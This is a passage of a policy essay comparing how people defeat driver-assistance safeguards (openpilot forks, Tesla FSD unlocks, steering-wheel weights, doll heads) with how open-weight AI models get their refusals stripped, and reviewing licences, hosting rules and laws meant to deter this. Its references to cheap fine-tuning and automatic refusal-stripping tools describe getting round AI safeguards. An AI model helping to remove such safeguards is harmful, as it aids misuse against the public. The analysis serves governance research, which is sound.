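On November 30, comma.ai published its driving code for anyone to use, along with plans for hardware that hobbyists could build. *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* (Korosec, 2016) describes the release as a way to get around regulators and improve the software quickly. Within half a day, people on the project's forum were trying to adapt the code to older Teslas and a Ford.

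NHTSA's letter stopped the sale of a kit, and five weeks later the software was available to everybody. A regulator can order a company to stop selling a device, but it can't easily retrieve code that people have copied. Korosec suggests that the letter mainly sped up a plan Hotz already had, so we shouldn't attribute the release entirely to it. Still, AI regulators could face a similar problem. If their rules burden developers who offer a model as a service but not those who publish its weights, some developers may choose to publish.

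The first public versions of openpilot didn't monitor the driver, but comma.ai added monitoring with a driver-facing camera in 2018. According to CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack*, the software showed a visual alert when the driver looked away and, if the distraction continued, beeped while gradually slowing the car to a stop. At the time, comma.ai sold hardware without the software needed to control a car, and users downloaded that software separately. Hotz's legal theory was that the company was only giving away free software, and that "software is speech". CleanTechnica expected the theory to fail eventually.

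Anyone who kept a copy of comma.ai's driving software from before 2018 still had a version with no attention check. The company could improve the safeguard only for people who chose to install the new version, and drivers who disliked being watched had a reason not to. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem whenever they release a model with better refusals, because the old one still works.

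### Limits in separate firmware

comma.ai designed openpilot around two requirements besides driver attention. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately, by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react.

The software that enforces these requirements is separate from the software that drives. It is part of the firmware, or built-in software, of the panda, a small device that connects openpilot's main computer to the car. The panda passes on driving commands only after the driver has turned on cruise control, and it must stop as soon as the driver presses the brake, according to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. It also limits what those commands can do. *Safety* describes the steering standards that comma.ai follows, under which the car takes about 0.9 seconds to move one meter sideways at the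 strongest permitted steering.

This arrangement lets people experiment with most of openpilot without much risk of making the car swerve. If someone installs a badly trained neural network that suddenly calls for a sharp left turn, the panda can enforce the limit without evaluating whether the turn makes sense. comma.ai holds that a Level 2 system can always safely do nothing, so the firmware can block a command without finding a better one.

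But doing nothing is safe only if somebody is ready to drive. If the software stops steering partway through a curve, an attentive driver can take over, while a sleeping one may leave the road. The firmware limits therefore depend on driver monitoring, which is part of the main software that fork developers are otherwise free to change. comma.ai uses a technical barrier against sudden movements but relies largely on a rule to protect driver attention.

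A skilled person could get past this barrier too by rewriting the firmware, whose code is also public. The barrier mostly protects against mistakes, and that protection is valuable in a project where many people make changes and few mean harm.

An open-weight model has no equivalent of the panda. Its refusals aren't a separate component, so a developer can't tell people they may change anything except the refusals, and a user can leave out an external filter. A safeguard is harder to discard when it is built into a part the product needs. Someone who removed the panda would also disconnect openpilot from the car, and would need to replace it with something that did the same job.

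### The rules for forks

comma.ai's rules for forks cover the parts that the design doesn't protect well. A fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring, or the checks that catch excessive steering and braking. If its developers change the safety code itself, they must pass comma.ai's safety tests, and they also lose the right to use the openpilot trademark.

Developers who change comma.ai's safety limits in a fork of openpilot lose the right to use the openpilot trademark, even if the fork passes every test. The name is therefore supposed to assure users that a fork has comma.ai's own safety limits, not just limits that another programmer considers equivalent. This helps users who care about those limits, but it doesn't stop anyone from installing a fork with another name.

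The main penalty is a ban from comma.ai's servers, which applies to the fork's users as well as its developers. This gives users a reason to check what they are installing, and a fork that gets its users banned will probably struggle to attract more.

The developers of sunnypilot, the fork that adopted comma.ai's policy, threaten to ban violators' devices as well as their forks. They also list changes they won't support, such as letting the software keep controlling the car's speed after the driver presses the brake, or resume control automatically when the driver releases it.

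sunnypilot's adoption of the policy is real evidence that a rule can spread without a regulator. The developers of a separate project promised publicly to keep a safeguard that they had the technical ability to remove. They may have done so because they agreed with it, because they wanted to keep access to comma.ai's servers, or because a serious crash would hurt everyone who works on this software. We can't tell which reason mattered most.

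comma.ai has wanted people to depend on its servers from the beginning. When he published the code, Hotz told Korosec that his plan was to get people onto a comma network, much as Google gives away Android to keep people on its own. He thought that even 100 cars built by hobbyists would make comma.ai's network the second largest of its kind after Tesla's, and a rich source of driving data. So at least in that plan, each ban would cost comma.ai some data as well as costing the user a service. A company in that position has a reason to overlook violations, although it has a stronger reason to avoid being associated with a fatal crash.

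comma.ai can ban users from its servers, but its rules don't provide for switching off openpilot in a banned user's car. A ban doesn't affect a driver who never connects to the servers, and the company may never learn of one who privately edits a single copy. People who want to look at their phones while driving may be willing to give up server access. For them, comma.ai's policy is effectively just advice, which "strongly discourages" forks with missing or inadequate safety code.

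The published policies don't include how many forks or users comma.ai and sunnypilot have banned, or an estimate of how many people drive with weakened monitoring. We know that a prominent rule exists and that another project has adopted it, but without those numbers we can't tell how many people obey it.

### Tesla's remote shutdowns

Tesla doesn't need its customers' cooperation in the same way. By early April 2026 it was disabling Full Self-Driving in cars with regional unlock modules. According to Electrek, owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey said Tesla had woken their cars remotely, detected the module and removed Full Self-Driving, leaving only basic Autopilot. Teslarati also mentions cases in Japan and the UK.

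Reports differ on whether the shutdown was permanent. In one message to owners, Tesla called it a precaution and said some features might return after a software update. In China, though, Tesla reportedly told owners it had permanently banned them from Full Self-Driving, including some who had paid for it. Its response may have varied by country, or it may have treated some owners more harshly than others.

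Tesla also warned owners by email that they were "100% liable" for any accident while using such a device, and that it could refuse warranty repairs whether or not the device had caused the damage. Tesla North's *Tesla Korea and Government Warn Against Illegal FSD Activation* (2026) reports a similar position from Tesla Korea, which said that the warranty is valid only while the car remains in its factory-certified state, and that it may refuse service as soon as it detects a modification. A company can't settle its own liability by sending an email, but the warnings may have worried owners who had thought only about losing the feature.

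South Korea's transport ministry began tracking the unlocks in late March, after Tesla Korea reported them to the government as a cybersecurity threat. In April, the ministry said attempts had fallen sharply since Tesla began deactivating the feature remotely, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. Some owners kept trying, so the ministry asked the police to investigate.

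The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded* reports 85 attempts as of April 28, based on data released by a member of parliament. South Korea had 180,684 registered Teslas, of which only 4,292 could legally use the feature. If each attempt involved a different car, the attempts involved about one in every 2,000 ineligible cars. That share is far smaller than the unconfirmed reports of unlocking in China would imply.

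The drop in attempts is encouraging but hard to interpret. It came just after March 31, when the ministry publicly warned owners that they could go to prison. Some owners may have stopped because of that warning rather than anything Tesla did to their cars, and others may have learned to hide the evidence. Industry officials told The Investor that Tesla's blocking updates had limited effect. By October, Seoul police had identified 80 suspects, though some of those unlocks may predate the crackdown.

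Even so, unlike comma.ai, Tesla could find a car that its owner had secretly modified and remove the function the modification was meant to provide.

Regional unlocks are probably unusually easy to detect. Tesla knows which cars may use Full Self-Driving in which countries, so when the feature runs in an ineligible car, the car's activity contradicts the company's records. Fooling the attention check with a doll's head in front of the cabin camera creates no such contradiction, so Tesla's success against unlocks doesn't show that it could find most of the people who defeat the check.

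### When makers choose to use their power

The power to disable a feature protects the public only if the company wants to use it. Electrek accuses Tesla of a double standard because it cracked down on regional unlocks, which could get it into trouble with regulators, after promoting the influencer who appeared to be suppressing his attention reminders. Electrek calls suppressing the reminders arguably more dangerous, which seems right because an unlock leaves the attention check running.

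Tesla also seems to have been thinking about regulators. Carscoops points out that the crackdown came just as Dutch officials were expected to approve Full Self-Driving, which would open the way to the rest of Europe. Tens of thousands of unauthorized users would have been awkward at that moment. This doesn't make the shutdowns wrong, but we shouldn't expect a maker to put the same effort into stopping circumvention that doesn't hurt it.

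Governments can't easily identify violations themselves. In South Korea, privacy laws restrict the authorities' access to data from individual vehicles, so the police have to rely partly on what Tesla detects and decides to report.

Some owners object to Tesla's power to search a car's software and permanently remove a feature they have paid for, without asking first. Tesla has also removed features from people who hadn't tampered with anything. One man bought a used Model S from a dealer in December 2019 and then lost its driver-assistance features, as Jalopnik reported in *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice*. Regulators might welcome this power against unlock modules, but Tesla can also use it in a dispute about who paid for what.

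Approving the feature would remove much of the reason for regional unlocks, and some European countries have started to approve it. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande*, reports that by November 12, 2026 eleven EU countries allowed the feature, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Those countries have only a little more than 15% of the European population.

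Price is a separate motive. A Korean engineering professor told The Investor that American-built Teslas cost about 20 million won (over $13,000) more than Chinese-built ones, and that Full Self-Driving costs another 8 to 9 million won. Some owners seem to want the feature without paying either amount, so approval alone wouldn't satisfy them.

### Licenses and use policies for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't push updates to downloaded copies or see how people use them, but can still write rules. A license sets the legal terms for using, changing and sharing the model, and an acceptable-use policy lists prohibited uses, such as developing weapons.

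In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked how common these rules are among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They examined each model and its model card, the page on which the developer describes it. Nearly all of the models had a card and 85.0% had an explicit license, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

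Most of the licenses came from ordinary open-source software. About 61% of the models used a permissive license, most often Apache 2.0, which lets people do almost anything with the product. Under the accepted definition of open source, a license can't discriminate between fields of work, so it can't allow use in medicine but forbid use in weapons. If a developer attaches a use policy to such a license anyway, the license may override it.

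Chae and colleagues see other obstacles to enforcing a use policy:

- Users may never have agreed to it. American courts are generally skeptical of terms that a website merely links to.
- Users may never have seen it. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but doesn't mention it in their model cards or licenses.
- Copyright may not cover the weights at all, because it protects human authorship, and open-source licenses are basically copyright licenses.
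- The developer usually has no practical way to discover a violation.

The last obstacle, detecting violations, is the most serious. Better drafting could fix a missing link or a badly chosen license, and a court could decide that weights qualify for copyright, but a developer still wouldn't know that someone at home was using its model to write scam messages. Chae and colleagues studied documents, not lawsuits, so their figures can't show how often developers enforce their rules, but a developer that can't detect violations is unlikely to enforce its rules often.

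The rules can also vary within one company. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, attaches use restrictions to some of its models. It has also made smaller models by distillation, in this case by training models that other companies had published to imitate a larger one. These come with a permissive license plus any terms that applied to the models they were built from, so a user who wants to comply has to work out which terms apply.

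Some developers have written custom licenses that include a use policy, as Meta did for its Llama models. Chae and colleagues want this to become normal, and suggest a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models with a use policy attached. The EU AI Act may slightly discourage this. It generally exempts developers that use a free and open-source license from having to give documentation to companies that build on their models, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A developer that added use restrictions might lose this exemption if its license no longer counted as open source.

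comma.ai's rules have an advantage that most use policies lack. It regulates the change to the software, which anyone can inspect in a published fork. A use policy regulates what a person does afterward, usually in private. An AI developer could copy comma.ai more closely by prohibiting people from publishing versions with weakened refusals. It would then be able to test a published copy and see whether somebody had broken the rule. It would still need a way to make the publisher care.

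### Names, hosting sites and paid hosting

Barring stripped copies from using the original model's name probably wouldn't do much. If comma.ai's trademark rule works, it is because drivers may see the openpilot name as a sign of quality. People who publish stripped models, though, advertise the missing safeguards because their users want that. A developer might be able to keep the original name out of a copy's title, which would make the copy harder to find, but the publisher could presumably still mention which model it started from.

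Names could matter more to a business that adapts a model and sells the result. Its customers may want to know that the refusals still work, and they could learn this from a name that a company could use only after passing a set of safety tests. Like published filters, this scheme would protect people who want a safe model.

Hosting sites have more practical power than developers. A site like Hugging Face can find stripped models by searching its catalog, remove them, and close the accounts that uploaded them. Since a few accounts supply most of the downloads of these models, closing those accounts could affect many people, at least for a while.

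Chae and colleagues suggest that these sites could make people acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, let users report violations, and give well-documented models more prominence. The sites could also remove or restrict models that are repeatedly linked to documented misuse.

Requiring documented misuse would severely limit that last measure. People use downloaded models in private, so most misuse probably could not be traced to a particular model. A site could act on more models if it tested whether they still refused dangerous requests. But it would then also remove models that security researchers and novelists use, unless it gave approved users another way to get them.

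Thousands of stripped models are on Hugging Face, whatever its rules are. The company may have removed others, and it may not consider a lack of refusals a violation in itself.

Removing them would also affect fewer people over time. Copies already on people's computers would keep working, and their owners could upload them somewhere else. But a less convenient site would still put off some casual users.

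Companies that run models for paying customers have the most control. They choose which models to offer, and they can filter requests and close accounts even when the weights are public. Their control resembles Tesla's. The large service that Sokhansanj checked had almost no stripped models, perhaps because it banned them or customers didn't ask for them.

This kind of control should matter more for the largest models, which few people can run on their own computers. But a person can rent a bare server and install whatever they like. The company that owns the server may know only that a customer is using a lot of computing power. To check for stripped models, it would have to look at what its customers are running, and many ordinary businesses would object with good reason.

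Building an update channel or a remote shutoff into the weights would remove much of what makes open models attractive. A hospital that chose a local model for privacy would probably also dislike one that a developer could switch off. Tesla's customers accept the company's remote control over the car as part of buying it, even if some resent it, but many people choose open weights to avoid that kind of control.

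### Can a norm work without technical control?

openpilot is the best case here for the idea that a community can protect a safeguard with rules and useful services. It supports a weaker claim than it first seems to. comma.ai does have some technical control, because its servers can refuse a user and its firmware limits the damage from careless changes. And the evidence that the norm works consists mainly of developers saying that they follow it.

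Several conditions also help the norm hold. Most people install a fork for some other feature, and a bad crash would hurt the whole project. comma.ai runs the service it threatens to take away, and anyone can read a published fork's code to check whether it follows the rules.

Stripped models meet only the condition about visibility. Anyone can download one and test whether it refuses, but the missing refusals are the reason people want it. The user needs nothing more from the original developer after the download, so the developer has no service to withhold. Hosting sites do provide something useful, but they are separate companies with their own reasons to keep a large catalog. If somebody uses a stripped model to commit fraud, nobody is likely to trace the crime to the person who published the model.

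A norm is more likely to work with the many people who modify models for ordinary purposes. A company that weakened a model's refusals by accident would probably want to know. Developers and hosting sites could ask everyone who publishes a modified model to run a standard set of refusal tests and post the results, much as comma.ai requires safety tests for certain forks. Chae and colleagues have drafted a safety card that would include this kind of information and list the earlier models that influenced the new one.

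Their survey gives some reason to doubt that people would do this voluntarily. The amount of safety information on a model's card depended mostly on the developer and was essentially unrelated to how often people downloaded the model. A hosting site could steer users toward better-documented models by showing test results in its search listings or by listing untested models last.

Researchers could test the idea on openpilot first, because much of the evidence is already public. They could collect the published forks, check how many weaken the driver monitoring, and see whether those forks lose developers or users after comma.ai bans them. This would miss people who change their own copies in private, but it would show whether the threat of losing a useful service affects people who publish modified versions. A site that hosts AI models would most need to influence the equivalent group, the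 people who publish stripped models.

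## Laws against devices, sellers and users

comma.ai can ban a fork and Hugging Face can delete a model, but neither can fine anybody or send them to prison. Governments can do both. A law against circumvention can target the tool, the person who sells or hosts it, or the person who uses it.

Sellers are usually the easiest to find because they have to advertise, and stopping one may keep a product from thousands of buyers. Users are far more numerous and mostly act in private. Banning the device itself avoids the question of who is to blame, but someone then has to decide which devices the ban covers, and sellers can claim that a device is meant for something else.

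### An American order against a seller

On June 19, 2018, NHTSA announced that it had sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company selling a weight that fooled the force sensor in Tesla steering wheels. The company advertised it as a "nag reduction device". NHTSA (2018) told the company to certify by June 29 that it had stopped marketing, selling and distributing the product in the United States. Tesla supported NHTSA's demand, according to Claims Journal (2018), and within days the company's website had stopped taking American orders.

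The announcement explains its legal basis only briefly. NHTSA regulates "motor vehicle equipment", including accessories that people add to a car after buying it. It treated the weight as equipment whose "primary function" was to disable a safety feature, and didn't claim that the weight violated any particular safety standard. By 2018 the agency was taking a bolder view of its powers than in 1974, when it told a congressman that it had no remedy against the mail-order seller of an interlock override. The seller of the weight gave in so quickly that apparently no court had to decide whether the bolder view was right.

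According to CarComplaints (2018), the seller had described the weight on its website as "for Track Use Only" and told customers to keep their hands on the wheel. The seller also acknowledged there that the device restricted the car's safety features, and complained that Tesla's updates had made the reminders too frequent. Hardly anyone uses lane centering on a racetrack, so the track label looks like an attempt to shift the blame to the buyer.

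The advice about hands makes some sense, because Tesla's force sensor often missed hands that were on the wheel. An attentive driver could have had an honest reason to want the weight. But the weight would also silence the reminders for a driver who was asleep, and the seller couldn't know which kind of driver was buying it.

Electrek later found the product on sale again, listed on Amazon as a magnetic phone holder for $229, $30 more than its original price. The seller had removed every mention of Autopilot and added a warning not to use the holder while the car was moving. Other sellers advertised steering-wheel weights as relief for shoulder pain. *Amazon Pulls Steering Wheel Weights Used to Trick Teslas* (Evans, 2023) describes how Amazon took down several such listings in July 2023 after reports that drivers were using the weights to fool Autopilot.

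The 2018 letter mainly stopped a company from openly advertising the weight to Americans. The company kept selling the original version abroad. The letter may still have reduced sales, since a driver looking for a way to stop the reminders is less likely to find a product sold for shoulder pain. Tesla's switch to the cabin camera probably did more to make the weights obsolete, though some drivers then turned to doll heads.

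### The ban on disabling safety equipment

American law also has a general ban on disabling safety equipment, usually called the make-inoperative rule. It dates from October 27, 1974, the day on which the law ending the interlock requirement was enacted. Under the U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, a violation has four elements:

- The offender is a manufacturer, distributor, dealer, rental company or repair business.
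- It knowingly makes part of a device or design element inoperative.
- That device or element is in the vehicle to comply with a federal safety standard.
- The business has no reasonable belief that the vehicle will stay off the road, apart from testing, while the part doesn't work.

In a 2002 letter to a company that adapts vehicles for people with disabilities, NHTSA said that any business that customizes vehicles for pay counts as a repair business under the federal rule. Such a business can break the rule even when the owner asked for the change. The rule doesn't apply to owners who modify their own cars, although state law may forbid the modification.

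Driver monitoring falls outside the rule for a separate reason, which is that no federal standard requires it:

| Who disables the safeguard | Seat belts, which a federal standard requires | Driver monitoring, which no federal standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| A repair shop, at the owner's request | Prohibited, with some exemptions for disability | Not covered |
| The owner | Not covered | Not covered |

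The rule therefore covers almost none of the circumvention described so far. Even a garage that charged to install a device suppressing the attention reminders would seem to be outside it, unless the device also disabled something a standard requires.

An NHTSA standard for driver monitoring, which the NTSB wants, would automatically bar dealers and repair shops from disabling the equipment that carmakers install to meet it. This could matter, because some drivers in the 1970s had a mechanic or dealer disable their seat-belt interlock. The ban would not apply to an owner who puts a doll on the dashboard.

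Congress can also exempt a safeguard that people dislike. The original rule didn't apply to seat-belt interlocks and buzzers, so federal law let a garage disconnect one for a customer. Congress removed this exemption in 2012, 38 years later.

A similar rule for AI models would first have to list required safeguards, since it makes little sense to ban people from removing something that developers don't have to include. It would also bind businesses more effectively than hobbyists, who may use anonymous accounts, because a company that fine-tunes models for paying customers has an address and a reputation.

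### Prosecuting drivers

On October 27, 2026, police in Seoul, South Korea, announced a case against 80 Tesla owners over bypassing the regional lock on Full Self-Driving. The maximum penalty is two years' imprisonment or a fine of 20 million won, which Tom's Hardware puts at about $15,000. *Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre* (Schock, 2026), a German summary of the press coverage, reports that the police knew of no crashes caused by the unlocks.

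*80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* (Kenney, 2026) and some other news reports said that police had arrested all 80 owners, but Schock reports that police sent the cases to prosecutors without arresting anyone. The confusion may come from translating *geomgeo*, the word used by the Korean business newspaper Edaily (2026). Korean police use it for catching a suspect, whether or not they hold the person in custody. Prosecutors still have to decide whether to charge the owners, so the referral does not establish guilt.

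The police accuse these owners of making unauthorized changes to their cars, an offence under the Motor Vehicle Management Act. The police don't need to show that anybody stopped watching the road, which probably makes the cases easier to prove. The cases are poor evidence of how the law would treat a driver who fools the cabin camera with something like a doll's head, because that doesn't alter the car.

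Police seized only 21 devices from the 80 suspects, so many of the cases presumably rest on other evidence, such as data from Tesla. Seoul Shinmun reports that some suspects built their own devices from open-source code, so seizing devices also does little to limit the supply. Loynds traces the unlock to a program that a developer in the Netherlands published online. The Korean police could much more easily reach the people using such code than the person who wrote it.

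In China, a driver named only as Wang switched on his car's partial automation after drinking, used a device to evade its attention monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, where passersby found him and alerted the police. A court convicted him of dangerous driving and sentenced him to a month and 15 days of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan (about $580), according to China Daily's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026).

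The Supreme People's Court published Wang's case on February 13, 2026 as a guiding case, meant to show lower courts how to decide similar ones. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes it as setting a unified standard for courts nationwide. Under that standard, whoever turns on the automation is still the driver, even if they sit in another seat or use a device to evade the monitoring.

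Wang's offence was drunk driving, though, and the device mattered mostly because he could have used it to argue that the car was driving and he was only a passenger. The guiding case rules out that argument, but it doesn't settle what a sober driver would face for using the same device on a trip where nothing went wrong.

It is also only one case. Wei (2026) reports in *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例* that Chinese courts accepted more than 230,000 dangerous-driving cases in 2025, but does not say how many involved devices that evade monitoring.

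Wei's article calls such accessories illegal, but none of the five guiding cases the court published that day was against a seller. Doll heads were on sale in China four months later, so some sellers evidently weren't deterred. Chinese authorities may have acted against sellers in less prominent cases, but the guiding cases put responsibility on the driver.

Police found Wang because his car was blocking a road, and the Korean police had help from Tesla. Police have no similar way to find someone who runs a stripped model at home. A law against using one would mostly add a charge when police had already found another crime, such as fraud. That could still help prosecutors, but the law probably wouldn't worry many people who download these models out of curiosity.

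### European rules for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer. In July 2025, the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on when someone who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that only a significant modification makes someone a provider. Removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant, a gap the paper calls a "regulatory blind spot".

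A rough calculation gives a sense of how far below. A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Eight billion weights was the most common size among the stripped models that Sokhansanj counted. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, while fine-tuning it on ten million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷, roughly 1.5 million times fewer. Ten million tokens is a high estimate, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment that compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten examples.

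The original developer of such a model might not have the heaviest duties either. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as one indication that a model is general-purpose, so this model would probably qualify. But the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times the computing in the example.

The blind spot exists because the amount of computing stands in for how much a modification matters. This works reasonably well for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails, which uses little computing and changes little that a regulator cares about. Stripping a model's safeguards also uses little computing, but it changes how the model responds to the requests that regulators worry about.

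A threshold low enough to cover people who strip safeguards would also cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model for harmless reasons. The Commission could instead define a significant modification partly by its effect, such as a large drop in refusals on a standard test. Even then, the people covered would take on a provider's duties, such as documenting the model, and an anonymous account that publishes stripped models seems unlikely to fulfil them.

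*The Open-Weight Paradox* points to another European law, the revised Product Liability Directive, under which a business that deploys a modified model can be liable for harm. That gives businesses a reason to check whether their changes have weakened the model's refusals. The paper acknowledges that liability does much less about misuse by people who aren't running a business.

### The British offence

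The UK's approach is narrower and much harsher. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, which should cover both a file of model weights and a website that runs the model for customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

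The offence fills a gap in earlier law, which banned making, possessing or sharing abuse images but didn't cover the models built to generate them. According to the UK government's factsheet on the Act (2026), offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found one webpage linking to models made to depict 128 named victims.

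The Act makes it an offence to make, supply or possess an image generator, so it covers suppliers and users as well as the tool itself. It is more lenient with hosting companies, which commit no offence by storing a user's upload if they didn't know what the file was and promptly remove it, or block access, after finding out. A host therefore has no general duty to search its catalog, but it takes a serious legal risk if it ignores a credible report.

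According to the official text, this offence was still not in force in late August 2026. The Act became law on April 29, but ministers decide when most of its provisions take effect. A first group took effect on June 29, and the law firm DWF expected others to follow in stages, according to its briefing for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). No court could have interpreted the offence by late August, so how it applies to borderline models is partly guesswork.

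The offence doesn't apply to most stripped models. It covers making or adapting something to create abuse images, which usually means giving a model an ability rather than removing a refusal. Someone who strips a language model so that it will write violent fiction hasn't adapted it for that purpose.

An image model whose publisher has removed its filters to allow adult pornography is harder to classify. It may also be able to produce abuse images, but the publisher could argue that this wasn't the purpose of the change. Possessors and suppliers also have a defence if they didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, that they had such a generator. That defence would be less plausible for a publisher who had read comments from users producing abuse images with the model.

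The government promises in its factsheet that the offence won't criminalize AI developers whose models offenders misuse. But legitimate testers may have to possess one of these models to investigate it. The Act has defences for preventing or investigating crime, and for the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom. It also gives ministers the power to let approved organizations test models. An independent researcher would have to fit into one of these categories or risk prosecution.

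Parliament could write such a severe law because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a model adapted to make abuse images. A text model stripped of its safeguards has many legitimate uses, such as writing crime novels and doing security research, so the same penalties for possessing one would be much harder to justify.

### What is a tool mainly for?

A ban on defeat devices needs a definition that excludes ordinary products. One option is a main-purpose rule, which would ban the sale or publication of any product whose main purpose is to disable a safeguard. NHTSA came close to this in 2018 with the phrase "primary function". The British offence also depends on what an item was made or adapted to do, but this doesn't have to be its main purpose.

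The rule easily covers a weight sold as a "nag reduction device." When a seller claims an innocent use, a court would have to look past the label, or sellers could avoid the rule by rewording their labels. A $229 phone holder that drivers aren't supposed to use while driving is poor value as a phone holder, which suggests that people buy it for something else, and customer reviews may show what that is.

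Doll heads are harder to regulate because a small doll can also be a dashboard decoration. A toy shop that sells one to a child isn't selling a defeat device, even if another customer puts the same doll in front of a cabin camera. The rule would have to cover how a seller presents the doll, not just the doll itself. It could then apply to a seller who recommends the doll to Tesla owners but not to the toy shop. It might still miss a seller who doesn't mention this use and relies on customer reviews to explain it.

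Whether a rule covers published code depends largely on which safeguards the rule protects. The Dutch developer's program is for regional unlocks, so a rule protecting only attention checks wouldn't cover it. A rule broad enough to protect every legal or commercial restriction in a product would, but it would also cover a lot of software that few people consider dangerous. In the United States, the publisher might also argue, like Hotz, that software is speech.

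A court would also have to decide how much the publisher's encouragement matters. China's top court considered a similar question about drunk driving in another of its February guiding cases. Someone who tricks or incites another person into driving drunk can be an accomplice if the circumstances are serious, but someone who only tells a drunk driver that the police won't notice may not be, in an ordinary case. By analogy, a programmer who publishes code and also coaches users on hiding it from the police seems more responsible than one who only publishes the code, though neither country's law necessarily makes that distinction for software.

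The rule can also fail if a court considers the whole product. An openpilot fork without driver monitoring is mainly for driving a car, and a stripped model is mainly for answering questions, so neither would count as a defeat device. It makes more sense to ask what the modification was for. The answer is obvious if somebody removed only the monitoring or the refusals, but often it won't be. For example, one round of fine-tuning might make a model better at French and worse at refusing, and the publisher could say they intended only to improve its French.

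Regulators could instead test the modified model, as comma.ai does with some forks of its software. A test would also catch accidental changes, so it would be a better basis for ordering a model withdrawn than for sending someone to prison.

A main-purpose rule should not ban a general fine-tuning library, which is code for adjusting a model's weights. The same code can teach a model legal vocabulary or remove its refusals, and banning it would stop much of the useful work on open-weight models. The free program that strips refusals automatically is a much clearer target because it has no other purpose. A library that includes a ready-made recipe for stripping refusals falls between the two. The rule could cover the recipe without covering the library, though an experienced user could probably strip refusals without the recipe.

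A ban on the stripping program might therefore affect casual users more than experts. To reach people who download stripped copies, the rule would also have to cover those copies, including free ones, and the sites that host them.

A stripped model offered for research is the hardest case for the rule, because someone removed the refusals on purpose and may have had a good reason. The main purpose of the change was to disable a safeguard, even if the publisher's motive was to study how safeguards fail. A "for research only" label can't be enough to exempt the model, or every publisher would use one, much as the seller of the steering-wheel weight wrote "for Track Use Only".

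An exemption could depend on how the researcher shares the model. Sending it to named colleagues who agree not to pass it on serves the research and keeps the number of copies small. A researcher who posted it on a public page would need to explain why the work required that. Such a system would make access harder for some independent researchers, especially those without a university or company to vouch for them.

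## Foreseeable misuse and what makers owe

Most of the laws described so far apply to people who sell, modify or use a product after its release, and place few duties on the company that designed the safeguard. Foreseeable misuse is wrong use that a maker could have predicted and may therefore be expected to design against. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on its chairs.

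Foreseeable misuse includes more than circumvention. A driver who gradually starts looking at a screen is misusing partial automation without trying to defeat a safeguard, and most of the evidence from cars is about drivers like that.

### Why a maker might share the blame

The argument goes like this:

1. The maker can predict the misuse.
2. It can reduce the misuse, or the harm from it, at a reasonable cost.
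3. It profits from the product.
4. So it shares responsibility for the harm, even though somebody else misused the product.

Predicting the misuse isn't enough by itself. Every knife maker knows that some buyers will hurt people, and few of us blame the knife maker, because it can't do much about it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that helps here. In a slightly adapted form, a maker should take a precaution if

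B < ΔP × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and ΔP is how much the precaution lowers the chance of that loss. (Hand used the whole probability of an accident.) Nobody can fill in these numbers exactly, but the formula shows that a maker doesn't owe people a precaution that wouldn't work.

Profit is the weakest premise, since comma.ai and many AI developers give their software away. It matters mostly because a company has too little reason to fix a convenience feature that earns it money when the crashes harm strangers. In the two Ford crashes, all three people who died were in other vehicles, and NTSB investigators found that both Ford drivers had only minor injuries.

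### Why the user might deserve the blame

A carmaker can reply that it told the driver what to do. Ford's manual makes drivers responsible for watching the road at all times. Someone who fools a camera understood the warning well enough to get around it and chose to do so. That driver could easily look up, whereas a stricter monitor costs money and annoys attentive owners too. If carmakers had to pay for these crashes, they would charge careful owners for the behavior of careless ones, or stop selling a feature that many people use responsibly.

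A crash in Texas shows how strong this reply can be. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A better attention check would probably not have helped. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, as Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports.

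The reply works less well for ordinary inattention, because a driver whose mind wanders hasn't chosen to stop paying attention. Deterrence also depends on drivers expecting trouble, and someone who has made the same trip a hundred times without incident doesn't expect any. The NTSB considers warnings and instructions of limited use, and prefers automation designed to keep drivers engaged. Even if the driver is the easiest person to deter on a given trip, a carmaker can change millions of cars with one software update.

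### The Autopilot investigation

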